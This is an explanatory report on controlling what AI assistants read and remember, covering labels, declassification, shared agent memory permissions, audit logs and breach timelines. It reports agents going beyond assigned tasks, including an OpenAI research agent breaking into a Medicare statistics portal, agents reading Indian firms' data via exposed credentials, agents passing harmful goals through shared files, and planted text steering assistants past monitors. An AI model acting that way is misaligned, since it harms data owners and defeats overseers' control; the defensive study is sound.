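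With 32 agents running at once on a customer service benchmark, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor. Agents on that benchmark completed more tasks with FORGE, 81.5% instead of 74.7% for an airline and 87.4% instead of 86.3% for a shop, because a refusal gave them a chance to correct a mistake. These tests enforced business rules, such as who may get a refund. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every dependency, since a missing arrow would hide the plan's influence on everything after it.

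### When one passage restricts everything

The main objection to labels is that they only become more restrictive. Suppose the assistant reads *n* passages, and Ben has permission to read each one with independent probability *b*. The chance that Ben may still receive the assistant's output is then *b*ⁿ. With *b* = 0.9, that is 35% after ten passages and 1.5% after 40. Passages on the same project tend to have the same readers, so the real decline would be slower, but a long session will usually include something that Ben isn't allowed to see.

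The basic agent's results show how much work this can block. Its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0% when the researchers added label checks. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar loss when they reproduced FIDES's policy in FORGE, using AgentDojo's standard agent without hidden variables. They compared it with a policy of their own, which examines where each action and its arguments came from instead of judging the whole context. All three agents in the table also had the defence that repeats the user's request:

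| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| Policy on the origin of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The second policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with almost the same security. When the researchers stopped counting attacks whose actions FORGE had fully blocked, the attack rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks changed only the agent's final answer, which neither policy checked. FIDES also treats answers to the user as harmless by default. This is reasonable if only Mara reads them, but in a group chat with Ben, answers need the same check as messages.

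One way to avoid the problem is for the assistant to write to Ben in a new session that contains only material he may read. This prevents leaks from the old session only if nothing from that session enters the new one. Even the instruction "tell Ben about the budget" carries the label {Mara} if the old session wrote it after reading the plan, so the new session has to start from Mara's own request. Separate sessions don't help when one answer needs both sources.

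Hidden variables keep a single session usable as long as the model only has to pass restricted text along. They helped in the FIDES tests, but every question to the second model adds a step, and GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model when needed.

Another approach is to use finer labels. FIDES can label each field of a tool result separately, so that an email's trusted date doesn't inherit the untrusted label of its body. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the other messages weren't used to generate it, although the choice of what to leave out may depend on restricted text.

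The policy on the origin of each action is also more fine-grained, but it mainly checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target is legitimate. If Mara asks the assistant to send Ben a summary of the plan, the request is genuine, so the firm would still need a reader check to stop the summary from reaching him.

### Who may approve a release

Sometimes Ben should receive information derived from the plan, such as the new training budget without the reason for it. Under the rule for combining labels, the budget figure remains restricted to Mara. Sharing it with Ben requires *declassification*, an approved exception that gives derived data a label permitting more readers than its sources allow.

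Approval should come from the plan's owner, here the personnel department, or from someone the department has authorised. The assistant can't be trusted to give approval, because planted text may be steering it. Mara has permission to read the plan, but that doesn't imply permission to decide who else learns what it contains.

The approver needs to see the exact text, its recipients and the restricted passages behind it. A request to "share the budget summary" is not specific enough, because one version might give only a total and another might mention Leeds. The approval should lapse if the text or recipients change. Labels don't record what Ben already knows, so the approver still has to judge what he could work out by combining that knowledge with the figure.

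A firm can't ask the personnel department about every message, because frequent confirmation prompts, Costa and colleagues warn, tire people out and leave them open to manipulation. An owner can instead approve a type of release in advance, such as department totals but no individual figures. Costa and colleagues also discuss a rule under which confidential data may leave only when the context contains nothing untrusted. The rule keeps an attacker from triggering a release, but it treats every release in a trusted context as intentional, so Mara's original message to Ben would have gone through.

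### Thoth: release rules attached to the data

*Thoth* (Elnikety, Mehta and colleagues, 2016), a search system that predates the current generation of language models, let data owners set release rules in advance. It attached policies to files, database entries and network connections. A module in the Linux kernel intercepted reads and writes, and a separate monitor decided whether to allow them. A program inside the protected area could read anything, but the policies of everything it had read then applied to whatever it wrote.

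Such a system needs declassification to support features like a search index. The index draws on everyone's documents, and usually no user is allowed to read all of them, so without declassification nobody could see any search results. In Thoth, each owner's policy could allow derived data to leave only as a list of valid document identifiers. Users still needed permission to read a document before they could open it from the list. If the identifiers were themselves sensitive, a stricter version of the policy required the list to be at least as restricted as every document on it.

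In Thoth, data owners usually chose their policies from templates that the provider's compliance staff had written. A policy could make data public after a certain date, or let an employee read it only after a signed entry appeared in a log that nobody could alter. Thoth's monitor checked these conditions, so the search program didn't have to be trustworthy.

The researchers added Thoth to Apache Lucene, a widely used search engine, by changing about 50 of its 300,000 lines of code. They measured the overhead on a copy of Wikipedia:

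| | Without Thoth | With Thoth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the index | 1,956 minutes | 1,969 minutes | +0.65% |
| Searches per second, two servers | 320 | 308 | −3.6% |
| Average time per search | 47.1 ms | 53.8 ms | +14.2% |

Small operations slowed more. Reading a 4-kilobyte file took about 11% longer under a simple policy and two and a half times as long under the one that required a log entry. After each session, Thoth also had to restart the program that served users, to clear the restrictions it had accumulated. Restarting reduced searches per second by 15.8% when each session had a single query, but made little difference when sessions had five or more. It is equivalent to giving an AI assistant a new context for each user.

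Elnikety and colleagues then reintroduced known Lucene bugs, including some that could put one user's private documents in another's results. Thoth blocked every resulting violation. It also stopped a modified search program from returning text instead of identifiers. But a malicious program could have encoded private text in its choice of documents to list, and the researchers excluded that attack from their guarantee. They considered it unlikely because an attacker would first have to get code into the search program. If a language model chooses the documents, an attacker might be able to influence the choice just by planting a sentence in text the model reads.

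A later thesis by Elnikety reduced the work at run time by analysing the programs and their input data beforehand and giving the operating system detailed permissions to enforce. This approach suits an indexer, which does the same job every night. Mara's assistant decides what to read as it goes, so most of its checks would still have to happen at run time.

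## Memory shared by several agents and users

Giving each user a new context removes what the assistant has read for other people, but not what it has saved. Suppose Mara's assistant works on the training budget with the redundancy plan in its context and saves a note to the firm's shared memory: "Training costs €40,000 less next year because 40 people are leaving." A week later, Ben asks his assistant why the training budget is smaller. His assistant starts with an empty context and never opens the plan, but it searches the shared memory and finds the note. Other people can later read what an assistant saves to shared memory, and the assistant may be unable to identify them when it saves the note.

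### What agents store between runs

*Agent memory* is whatever an agent saves in one run and loads in a later one. *AIM* (2026) cites a common division into working memory for the current task, episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for how to do things. A single record can mix several of these. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves the question, the background knowledge it used and its code, and reuses them as an example when a similar question comes up.

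*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that saves settings, generated code and a version history, but not conversations or tool logs. This leaves out a lot of incidental detail, but a setting such as "exclude the Leeds office from next year's figures" could reveal as much as a conversation.

The redundancy plan has an owner and a list of readers, but a note drawn from it has neither unless the memory system assigns them. The system therefore has to determine who may read the note and who may change it, and record which sources it came from. It also needs a rule for what happens to the note if Mara loses access to the plan or the personnel department deletes the plan.

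Keeping each user's notes separate would stop Ben from finding this note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of tests with invented users that traced leaks between users to searches over pooled entries. Using separate stores, filtering searches by owner, and checking the owner of each result each blocked the leak. But strict separation by owner also stops Ben from finding notes that Mara wants to share with him.

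### Private and shared tiers

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps two tiers of memory, one private and one shared. It stores permissions as bipartite graphs, in which lines connect members of one group to those of another. One line might connect Mara to the finance assistant, and another might connect the assistant to the payroll records. The graphs can change over time, so an administrator can remove a line when Mara changes jobs. Each saved fragment also carries a record of its origin.

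Write policies determine which fragments the system keeps and shares, and can transform a fragment first, for example by removing names. Read policies determine what an agent gets back. Both can depend on the user, the agent and the system as a whole. Rezazadeh and colleagues claim that their system provably follows these policies, but the policies themselves can be wrong. If the write policy puts Mara's note in the shared tier, Ben will learn about the redundancies even if every later read follows the rules. *AIM* automates sorting private memories from shared ones, and reports that no existing benchmark tests how well systems do this.

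### Permissions that follow the sources

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computes a note's permissions from its sources, without judging its content. When an agent writes a note, the system lists the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources it could see at that step. Under the intersection rule for reader labels, only agents allowed to read everything on that list may read the note. If no agent qualifies, only the agent that wrote the note can read it. If the note's references carry no permissions, every agent in the task can read it, which is a risky default if source tracking fails.

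In a search, MAP-Graph removes forbidden notes and ranks the rest by

score = *s* × *ρ*

where *s* is the similarity to the question and *ρ* is a trust value between 0 and 1, which falls if the note has untrusted, private or revoked ancestors. Because a forbidden note never enters the ranking, no degree of relevance can make up for a missing permission. MAP-Graph checks the supporting notes again before the agent acts, and requires a trust value of 0.30 for an answer but 0.85 for a high-risk action.

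Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software and research, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. MAP-Graph refused every unauthorised read that the test recorded. An adapted version of Collaborative Memory allowed 43%, but they say it isn't a full reproduction, so the figure is weak evidence about the original. The two percentages also have different denominators. On 540 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, both systems refused 1,334 reads, and the adapted version allowed another 990 that don't appear among MAP-Graph's recorded attempts.

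With MAP-Graph's permission filter removed, the share of tasks handled successfully rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.0%. Measured leakage stayed at zero because the later check still blocked most forbidden uses, but every unauthorised read succeeded. A firm that measured only answers and actions would therefore have preferred the version without the filter. The researchers reset the memory between tasks, so they didn't test cases like Ben's, where one task leaves notes for another.

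### Permissions that follow the audience

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, starts from the people present when the assistant learned something. The system is for a personal assistant that acts for one owner in private and group conversations. Each memory gets an audience *A*, the participants in the conversation where the assistant recorded it. If *V* is the set of people present later, the memory may enter the context only if

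*V* ⊆ *A*

If Mara discusses the plan alone with her assistant, *A* contains only Mara, so the assistant can recall the discussion when she is alone but not when Ben joins. If Mara and Ben were both in a group chat, the assistant can recall what was said there when it later talks to only the two of them.

Liu applies the same idea at each stage of handling a memory. If the system can't determine who is present, it saves nothing new and recalls only public memories. When it summarises memories with different audiences, it can write a separate summary for each audience or a single summary that only people in all of those audiences can read. If it doesn't have a complete record of the sources, it creates no usable summary.

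An owner can also give another audience access to a single memory. The system keeps these grants separate, so if Mara shares a note once with Ben and once with the sales director, the assistant still can't use it in a chat with both. A grant doesn't extend to later summaries, which might outlast the grant. The system checks permissions again before every call to the model, including retries.

Liu generated 10,000 conversation histories and found no forbidden memory in 200,000 contexts. An ordinary search without permissions put at least one in 82% of its contexts. The zero follows from the rule if the code is correct, so the effect on useful recall is more informative:

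| Method | Permitted evidence found in the top five results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no permissions | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 74.0% |
| Search 20 candidates, then filter | 97.2% |
| Audience check before ranking | 97.2% |

The audience check improved recall because facts about other people no longer competed for the five places. On one type of question, ordinary search found 97.4% of the evidence with no competing facts, but only 61.6% with eight. Filtering afterwards worked equally well here because eight competing facts couldn't fill the 20 candidate places, but a larger store could contain enough competing facts to fill them.

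A program generated these histories, and the search ranked results by keywords, so the recall figures may not apply to a firm's memory. The guarantee also depends on matching every email address, chat account and phone number to the right person. If the system matches Ben's account to Mara, it will give him her memories.

### A live memory service

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial service MemClaw while it was running. They used constructed notes and searches rather than a real workload, and some of them work for the company behind the service. MemClaw can limit a note to one agent, to a *fleet* of cooperating agents, or to the *tenant*, the customer whose agents they are. It also records each note's author and any older note it replaces.

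The researchers created four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet saved a secret for its fleet and another for itself, and every agent then searched for all eight. Searches returned the secret in 72 of the 164 cases where it should have been withheld, and missed it in four of the 28 where it should have been found. The search would produce exactly these numbers if it showed every fleet's secret to all the other fleets and hid every private secret even from its owner. If so, the filter failed for a whole category of notes rather than at random. But a separate test of 80 searches by agents outside a fleet found no leaks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

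An agent could also fetch a note directly by its identifier. MemClaw identified the requesting agent but checked only the tenant, so an agent could fetch another fleet's note without permission to read it. The company fixed this the next day. In a new test, the service answered all 36 such requests with "not found", which also hid the notes' existence.

Agents can share memory without using the memory service. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents given harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files. The firm therefore has to apply its rules for notes to any file that another agent might read.

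### Three rules for a derived note

Suppose Mara's note draws on the redundancy plan and the sales report. Carla, who works in personnel, may read both sources, while Ben may read only the sales report. The firm could protect the note in three ways:

- **Strictest source permission:** when the assistant saves the note, the system stores a list of the people who may read every source.
- **Original audience:** only the people in the original conversation, here just Mara, may read the note.
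- **Recheck the sources:** the system stores a list of sources, and checks the reader's current permission for each one whenever someone requests the note.

| | Strictest source permission | Original audience | Recheck the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks today | refused | refused | refused |
| Carla asks today | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Mara asks after losing access to the plan | allowed | allowed | refused |
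| Ben asks after gaining access to the plan | refused | refused | allowed |
| Mara asks after someone deletes the plan | allowed | allowed | refused, as there is no permission to check |
| Extra storage | about 63 bytes | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Checks per note | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The storage figures assume either one bit for each of the firm's 500 employees or 16 bytes for each identifier. All three figures are tiny compared with the note's search vector, which takes about 3 kilobytes if it has 768 numbers. Storage matters more if the system splits each note into separate versions for different audiences.

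Time matters mainly when the system rechecks sources. If a search returns ten notes with 12 sources each, the system has to make 120 checks, which at 10 milliseconds each take 1.2 seconds in sequence, or less if run in parallel. Checking 250 such notes before ranking them would require 3,000 checks. Notes based on other notes take further steps to trace. When Margalit and colleagues followed chains of four notes back to their origin in MemClaw, each step took a median of 0.29 seconds and a whole chain took about 1.2 seconds.

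The rules also differ in how much useful information they withhold. Under the strictest source permission, as with labels, every additional source can remove readers, even if it contributed nothing to the note. Limiting the note to its original audience excludes Carla, although she may read all of its sources. This rule can also admit the wrong readers, as it would admit Ben if the assistant had wrongly opened the plan in a chat that included him. Liu's full system reduces this risk by also checking the audience of the sources.

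Of the three, only rechecking responds when permissions change. To limit the number of checks, a firm could find candidates with a stored reader list and recheck only the final ten, as with ordinary search results. As there, newly granted access would not take effect until the stored list was updated.

None of the rules lets Ben learn the new training budget without also learning the reason for it, so the plan's owner would still have to declassify that figure.

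### Withdrawing and deleting

If the personnel department withdraws Mara's access to the plan, she will still remember some of it. Hiding the note from her is worthwhile anyway, because otherwise her assistant could retrieve the exact figures months later, or planted text could make the assistant send them to someone else.

When someone deletes a source, what should happen to the note depends on why they deleted it. If the firm has cancelled the redundancies, the note is now false. If the law requires the firm to erase the data, the firm must erase the note too. If someone was only tidying up old files, the note may still be useful. A memory system that receives only the message "file deleted" can't distinguish these cases, so the safe default is to hide the note until somebody decides.

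When someone revokes a source, MAP-Graph keeps the affected notes for later examination but restricts their use. It immediately updates notes that cite the source directly and those that already list it as a problem. The permission check doesn't follow the whole chain of parents, so a summary of a summary may remain readable. That summary's trust value falls to at most 15% of the source's level before small adjustments, which lowers its rank but doesn't necessarily keep it out of the context. Liu's design also leaves the text in storage, but a memory becomes unusable from the next model call if any of its sources, however distant, has been revoked.

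*Who Remembers What?* (2026) argues that people should be able to inspect and delete what a shared memory has learned from them. To find all the notes drawn from one person's data, the system must be able to trace that data forward to the notes, as well as trace each note back to its sources. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether deleted information becomes unrecoverable, using 91 long conversations among several people and 2,218 hidden checks. It also tests usefulness and access control, and reports a consistent tension among the three across memory systems and models.

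### Who may change a note

A person who is allowed to read a note shouldn't automatically be able to rewrite it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* describes a workspace system with three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit the results and the task's instructions, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data without changing the original.

MemClaw can reject even an authorised correction, because it filters out near-duplicates before it looks for contradictions. If Carla's assistant tries to replace "40 people are leaving" with "35 people are leaving", MemClaw may reject the new sentence because it is almost identical to the old one. In the researchers' test, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test's wording was repetitive. When it accepted both versions of a fact, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases.

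The firm also needs to know whether to trust a note that an outsider may have influenced. *Permit* presents a memory system that treats text from tools, files and websites as untrusted until a person or a checking model confirms the exact content for a particular tool. Once enough users have confirmed a shared note, others can use it without confirming it themselves. These confirmations only establish whether a note can be trusted, so the firm still needs a separate check of who may read it.

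### Contamination without an attack

A note in shared memory can have the right permissions and be correct for its author, yet mislead another reader. Suppose Mara tells her assistant that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the assistant saves this definition. When Ben later asks for last year's training costs, he means the calendar year, but his assistant uses Mara's definition and gives him the wrong total.

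In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with two agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent worked on two collections of hospital records, and the other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace where all users shared one conversation history. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but could cause errors for another, such as rounding costs or counting each patient once. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly without it, ran each pair three times, and counted the runs in which the stored convention changed the result.

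| Data | Conventions | Results changed | After cleaning the stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, hospital records | 11 | 60% | 41% |
| eICU, hospital records | 14 | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 9 | 57% | 6% |

These rates apply when a misleading convention is already in the memory and a related question follows. They don't measure how often that happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose the conventions to cause errors and paired them with tasks they might affect.

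For the last column, a language model rewrote each interaction before the system saved it, removing personal preferences and local definitions. This worked well on Slack, where the shared memory held only conversation. EHRAgent also saved code, so the rewriter could delete the sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding function, which the agent then copied for the next user. Conventions about the whole procedure were even harder to remove because they affected the order of the steps, not just a single line.

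Many of the failures were hard to notice. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, where the database was more complicated, the borrowed code produced no answer in 41% of the failures, which at least alerted the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest saving the user, task and scope with each item, rechecking the item before another user's session relies on it, and generating new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code. If Mara's definition were labeled "for Mara's cost estimate", Ben's assistant would have a reason to ask which year he meant.

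## Access records and audits after the fact

In March, Mara discovers that Ben has known about the redundancies since February. By then the firm can only try to find out how he learned of them, and how much it can learn depends on what its systems recorded at the time.

A *log* is a list of events in the order they happened. An *alert* is a message a program sends when an event or pattern looks wrong, so that somebody can look into it soon. An *audit* is a later review of recorded accesses to decide whether each one was permitted and justified. None of these is enforcement, because none blocks an access. A deferred check also comes late, but it can still discard the assistant's work, whereas an audit can only lead the firm to correct a rule, withdraw a permission or discipline someone.

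### When a later check is enough

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital, and the doctor on duty isn't on the list of people treating them. Many hospital systems let the doctor open the record after typing a reason, and a privacy officer reviews the access later. This is called *break-glass access*, after the glass over a fire alarm.

Let *q* be the share of such requests that are improper, *H* the harm done by an improper read, and *D* the harm done by refusing a proper one. Refusing every request does less harm than allowing every request only if

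*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If one request in 1,000 is improper, refusing them all is justified only if an improper read does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The patient could die because of a refusal, so the hospital allows the access and checks afterwards. With the redundancy plan, a wrongful refusal only makes Ben wait until someone corrects his permissions, whereas wrongly letting him read the plan can't be undone.

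Reviews also keep *q* low in a hospital, because doctors know they could lose their jobs for reading a neighbour's record. This deterrent is weaker for an AI assistant, because it has no job to lose and the firm may be unable to punish whoever planted a sentence in a passage the assistant reads.

### What each record needs

Auditing the assistant's accesses requires a record of each one. The table gives a sufficient record for one read of the plan and, for each field, the question an auditor couldn't answer without it. Each record also needs a time.

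| Field | Example | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Mara | Who was the assistant working for? |
| Agent | finance assistant, run 318 | Did Mara open the plan herself, or did an assistant? |
| Task | cost estimate, request 52 | Did the task need this passage? |
| Object and version | redundancy plan, version 7 | Did the assistant read the old figure of 40 people or the corrected 35? |
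| Operation | read | Did the assistant read the plan or change it? |
| Policy version | 112 | Did the rules in force at the time allow this? |
| Decision | allowed | Did the monitor permit the access or refuse it? |
| Reason | rule 9, Mara assigned to the costing project | Which rule applied, and were the facts behind it true? |
| Link to output | note 2041 | Where could the information have gone? |

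With a shared service account, the firm can't reliably fill in the user field. The policy version matters because rules change. If the firm tightened its policy on Tuesday, an auditor who applies the new rules to Monday's accesses will flag some that were allowed at the time.

The reason in the record should come from the monitor, which can list the rule it applied and the facts it used. A model can also explain why it requested a passage, but a planted sentence may have shaped that explanation. In March, the security company Delinea (2026) published a survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, 80% of whom said they couldn't always tell why a non-human account, such as an agent's, had taken a privileged action.

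The link to the output is the field that would help Mara most in March. An auditor can use it to trace the note that Ben read back to the plan, then look for other notes that drew on the same read. Without the link, the auditor has only the note and a list of everything the assistant read that day. Like a label on the whole context, the link may include sources that the model didn't use.

The log should also include refusals. If Ben's assistant requests the plan 30 times in an hour and the monitor refuses every time, no information has leaked, but someone may have planted instructions in a passage the assistant read.

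### Proving that an access was justified

In *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (2005), Cederquist, Corin and colleagues design a system that relies entirely on audits. It grants every access immediately, but the person or program responsible may later have to prove that the access was justified. The system is meant for organisations that share data but have no common component they all trust to enforce the rules.

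A logged action in their system has three parts:

⟨action, conditions, obligations⟩

The *conditions* are facts that held at the time, such as Mara's assignment to a project, and the system's environment must certify them. The *obligations* are other actions the actor has taken or promised to take in return for the permission.

Suppose the personnel department wrote the plan and sent Mara this policy, called *φ*:

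!report(Mara, personnel) → (assigned(Mara, costing) → read(Mara, plan))

She may read the plan if she is assigned to the costing project and reports the read to personnel. The exclamation mark means that each read needs its own report, whereas a question mark would let one report cover them all. When she opens the plan, her log gets the entry

⟨open₇(Mara, plan), {assigned(Mara, costing)}, {!report₈(Mara, personnel)}⟩

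To justify opening the plan, Mara has to derive read(Mara, plan):

| Step | Statement | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel sent *φ* to Mara | she received the message |
| 2 | Personnel says *φ* to Mara | a recipient may conclude this from a message |
| 3 | *φ* | a recipient may rely on what the sender said |
| 4 | assigned(Mara, costing) → read(Mara, plan) | the log lists report 8 as her obligation |
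| 5 | read(Mara, plan) | the log lists her assignment as a certified condition |

The auditor checks that the proof uses only logged conditions and obligations, and that the message in step 1 was sent to her. If the deadline for the report has passed, the report must also be in her log.

The proof relies on an action by the personnel department, so the auditor can ask that department to justify sending *φ*. Personnel created the plan and therefore owns it, and an owner may write any policy about its own data. Creating data needs no justification, so the auditor has nothing more to ask. Cederquist and colleagues show that this procedure always terminates.

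If Mara doesn't log the read, the auditor may still learn of it from someone who observed it. The system then treats the read as having no conditions or obligations, so step 4 fails even though she was assigned to the project. This gives honest people a reason to keep logs. But someone whose access nobody else can observe has a reason not to, since the auditor will probably never learn of an unlogged read.

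The logic works well for assigning responsibility. Suppose Mara tells Ben that he may read the plan, and he does. Ben can justify the read with her message, but Mara can't justify sending it, because she doesn't own the plan and personnel never let her give others permission to read it. The audit correctly identifies Mara as responsible, but only after Ben has read the plan.

Cederquist and colleagues built a program that checks proofs like this one. They assumed the logs were secure and left the withdrawal of permissions to later work. A single firm could handle withdrawal by having its identity system certify, at each read, that Mara is still assigned to the project.

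### Checking the purpose of processing

Their logic also leaves out purpose, which is central to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The firm collected its payroll passages to pay its staff, and Mara's assistant now uses them to estimate the cost of dismissing some of them. Her permission to read the passages doesn't determine whether this new purpose is compatible with the original one.

*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates legal rules from the judgements needed to apply them. The researchers wrote some of the GDPR's rules in eFLINT, a language for legal norms. A firm's privacy expert supplies the judgements, such as the legal basis for using the data and whether two purposes are compatible. The program then tries to derive an argument from the rules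 and judgements that a particular use is lawful, either before the data is used or during an audit.

In an audit, a regulator can dispute a single recorded judgement, such as the firm's view that costing redundancies is compatible with paying staff. Both sides then know exactly what they disagree about. An ordinary log of reads would look the same whether or not the two purposes were compatible.

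The researchers give three conditions for partly automating the audit report. The system must allow processing only when it can establish that the processing is lawful, it must keep a permanent record of how it established this, and it must record all processing as it happens. The firm also has to keep old versions of the rules and judgements. Their eFLINT interpreter exports the rules and facts it used but doesn't yet record how each conclusion followed from them, and they haven't tested the system in an audit.

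The program also depends on honest input. Someone could declare every purpose compatible, or leave out the fact that a file concerns a particular person, and the program would then approve unlawful uses. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore say that regulators would still have to carry out audits.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. In a *hash-chained* log, each record *r*ᵢ gets a code *h*ᵢ computed from the record and the previous code:

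*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Suppose the log has 1,000 records and someone changes "Ben" to "Mara" in record 500. The code for record 500 no longer matches, and correcting it would change every later code. An administrator who controls the log could recompute all 501 codes, so the firm has to keep copies of recent codes somewhere the administrator can't reach. If it sends the latest code to an outside service every hour, the administrator can secretly alter or delete only the records written since the last code was sent.

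*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard, requires a signed log entry for every decision about an agent's action. The system writes the entry before the action takes effect, so the entry is evidence that the system allowed the action but not that the action succeeded.

An intact hash chain shows that nobody has altered the records in a log, but it can't reveal an access that was never recorded. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log might contain no entry for the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that month, but told Korman that it would not issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers. A firm that had used those logs to find out who read a document could have reached the wrong answer without knowing it.

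Comparing two independent logs, as guardscope does, can reveal missing records. If the store's log lists 1,040 passages sent to the assistant and the assistant's log lists 1,000, the auditor needs to explain the 40-read difference.

A log with no refusals is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that no agent has attempted anything forbidden or that the monitor would allow anything. Fernandez proposes tracking how often agents' requests reach the monitor's limits, and testing the monitor with hypothetical requests when requests stop reaching those limits.

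### How long it takes to notice

Alerts should shorten the time between an access and its discovery, but most alerts in a busy system are false. Suppose the firm's 500 employees each give their assistants five tasks a day, and each task takes 40 reads, for a total of 100,000 reads a day. If ten of those reads are violations, and the alert system catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of legitimate reads, the security team gets nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 84 hours of work a day.

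Firms' own reports suggest that few quickly notice out-of-scope access. In September 2026, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Nearly all the leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools may access. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, about 51% of organisations checked access against the policy in real time. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that 19% noticed the latest out-of-scope access as it happened. Another 55% took a day or longer.

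Delinea sells software that authorises agents' actions in real time, so it benefits from results like these. The survey also relies on what the leaders remember and are willing to report. But it may overstate how quickly firms detect out-of-scope accesses, because respondents can only describe those that somebody eventually noticed. The share of all such accesses that firms notice immediately is probably below 19%.

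Only 36% of the leaders said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Even when auditors find a problem, the firm may not fix it. In a separate survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK, Delinea (2026) found that 95% were confident their access controls would withstand an external audit, yet 26% reported access problems that auditors had found in consecutive years.

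### Learning of a breach from the agent's developer

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent found a way to make the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages:

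| Date | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
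| 18 September | The team is still checking its logs against OpenAI's account | 91 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email after agent breached health* counts one more day because it dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

The agency apparently had logs it could search in September, but nothing in them had led anyone to investigate in June. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. It also reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Searching old records is therefore possible even at that scale, but it's expensive and begins after the access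 has happened.

On 15 October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI developers had disclosed similar incidents, in which their agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records at Indian organisations, including personal data. None of the organisations had detected the incidents, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*. CERT-In didn't name the organisations or the developers.

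Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents got in using credentials and connection settings the organisations had left exposed. This may help explain why nobody noticed. When an agent uses a valid credential, the log may record only that an authorised account read data it was allowed to read.

CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was still examining its logs 91 days after the access. A system that deletes records after 90 days would have erased the evidence by then.

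The outside developer's records may be the only ones that identify the agent and its task. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, recommends that a developer's notice include the time, the system and data reached, the credential or method used, what the developer did to stop the access, and the evidence it kept. The notice should also separate established facts from uncertainties.

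### Legal duties to keep logs

Indian organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The deadline has no effect on incidents they never notice. Australia plans to place a reporting duty on AI developers as well. In November 2026 its government accepted a recommendation that they must report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems. The government intends to introduce the law in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

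The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. The Act prescribes specific log fields only for certain biometric systems and doesn't require a log of every passage an assistant reads, so a firm could comply without recording everything in the table for Mara's read.

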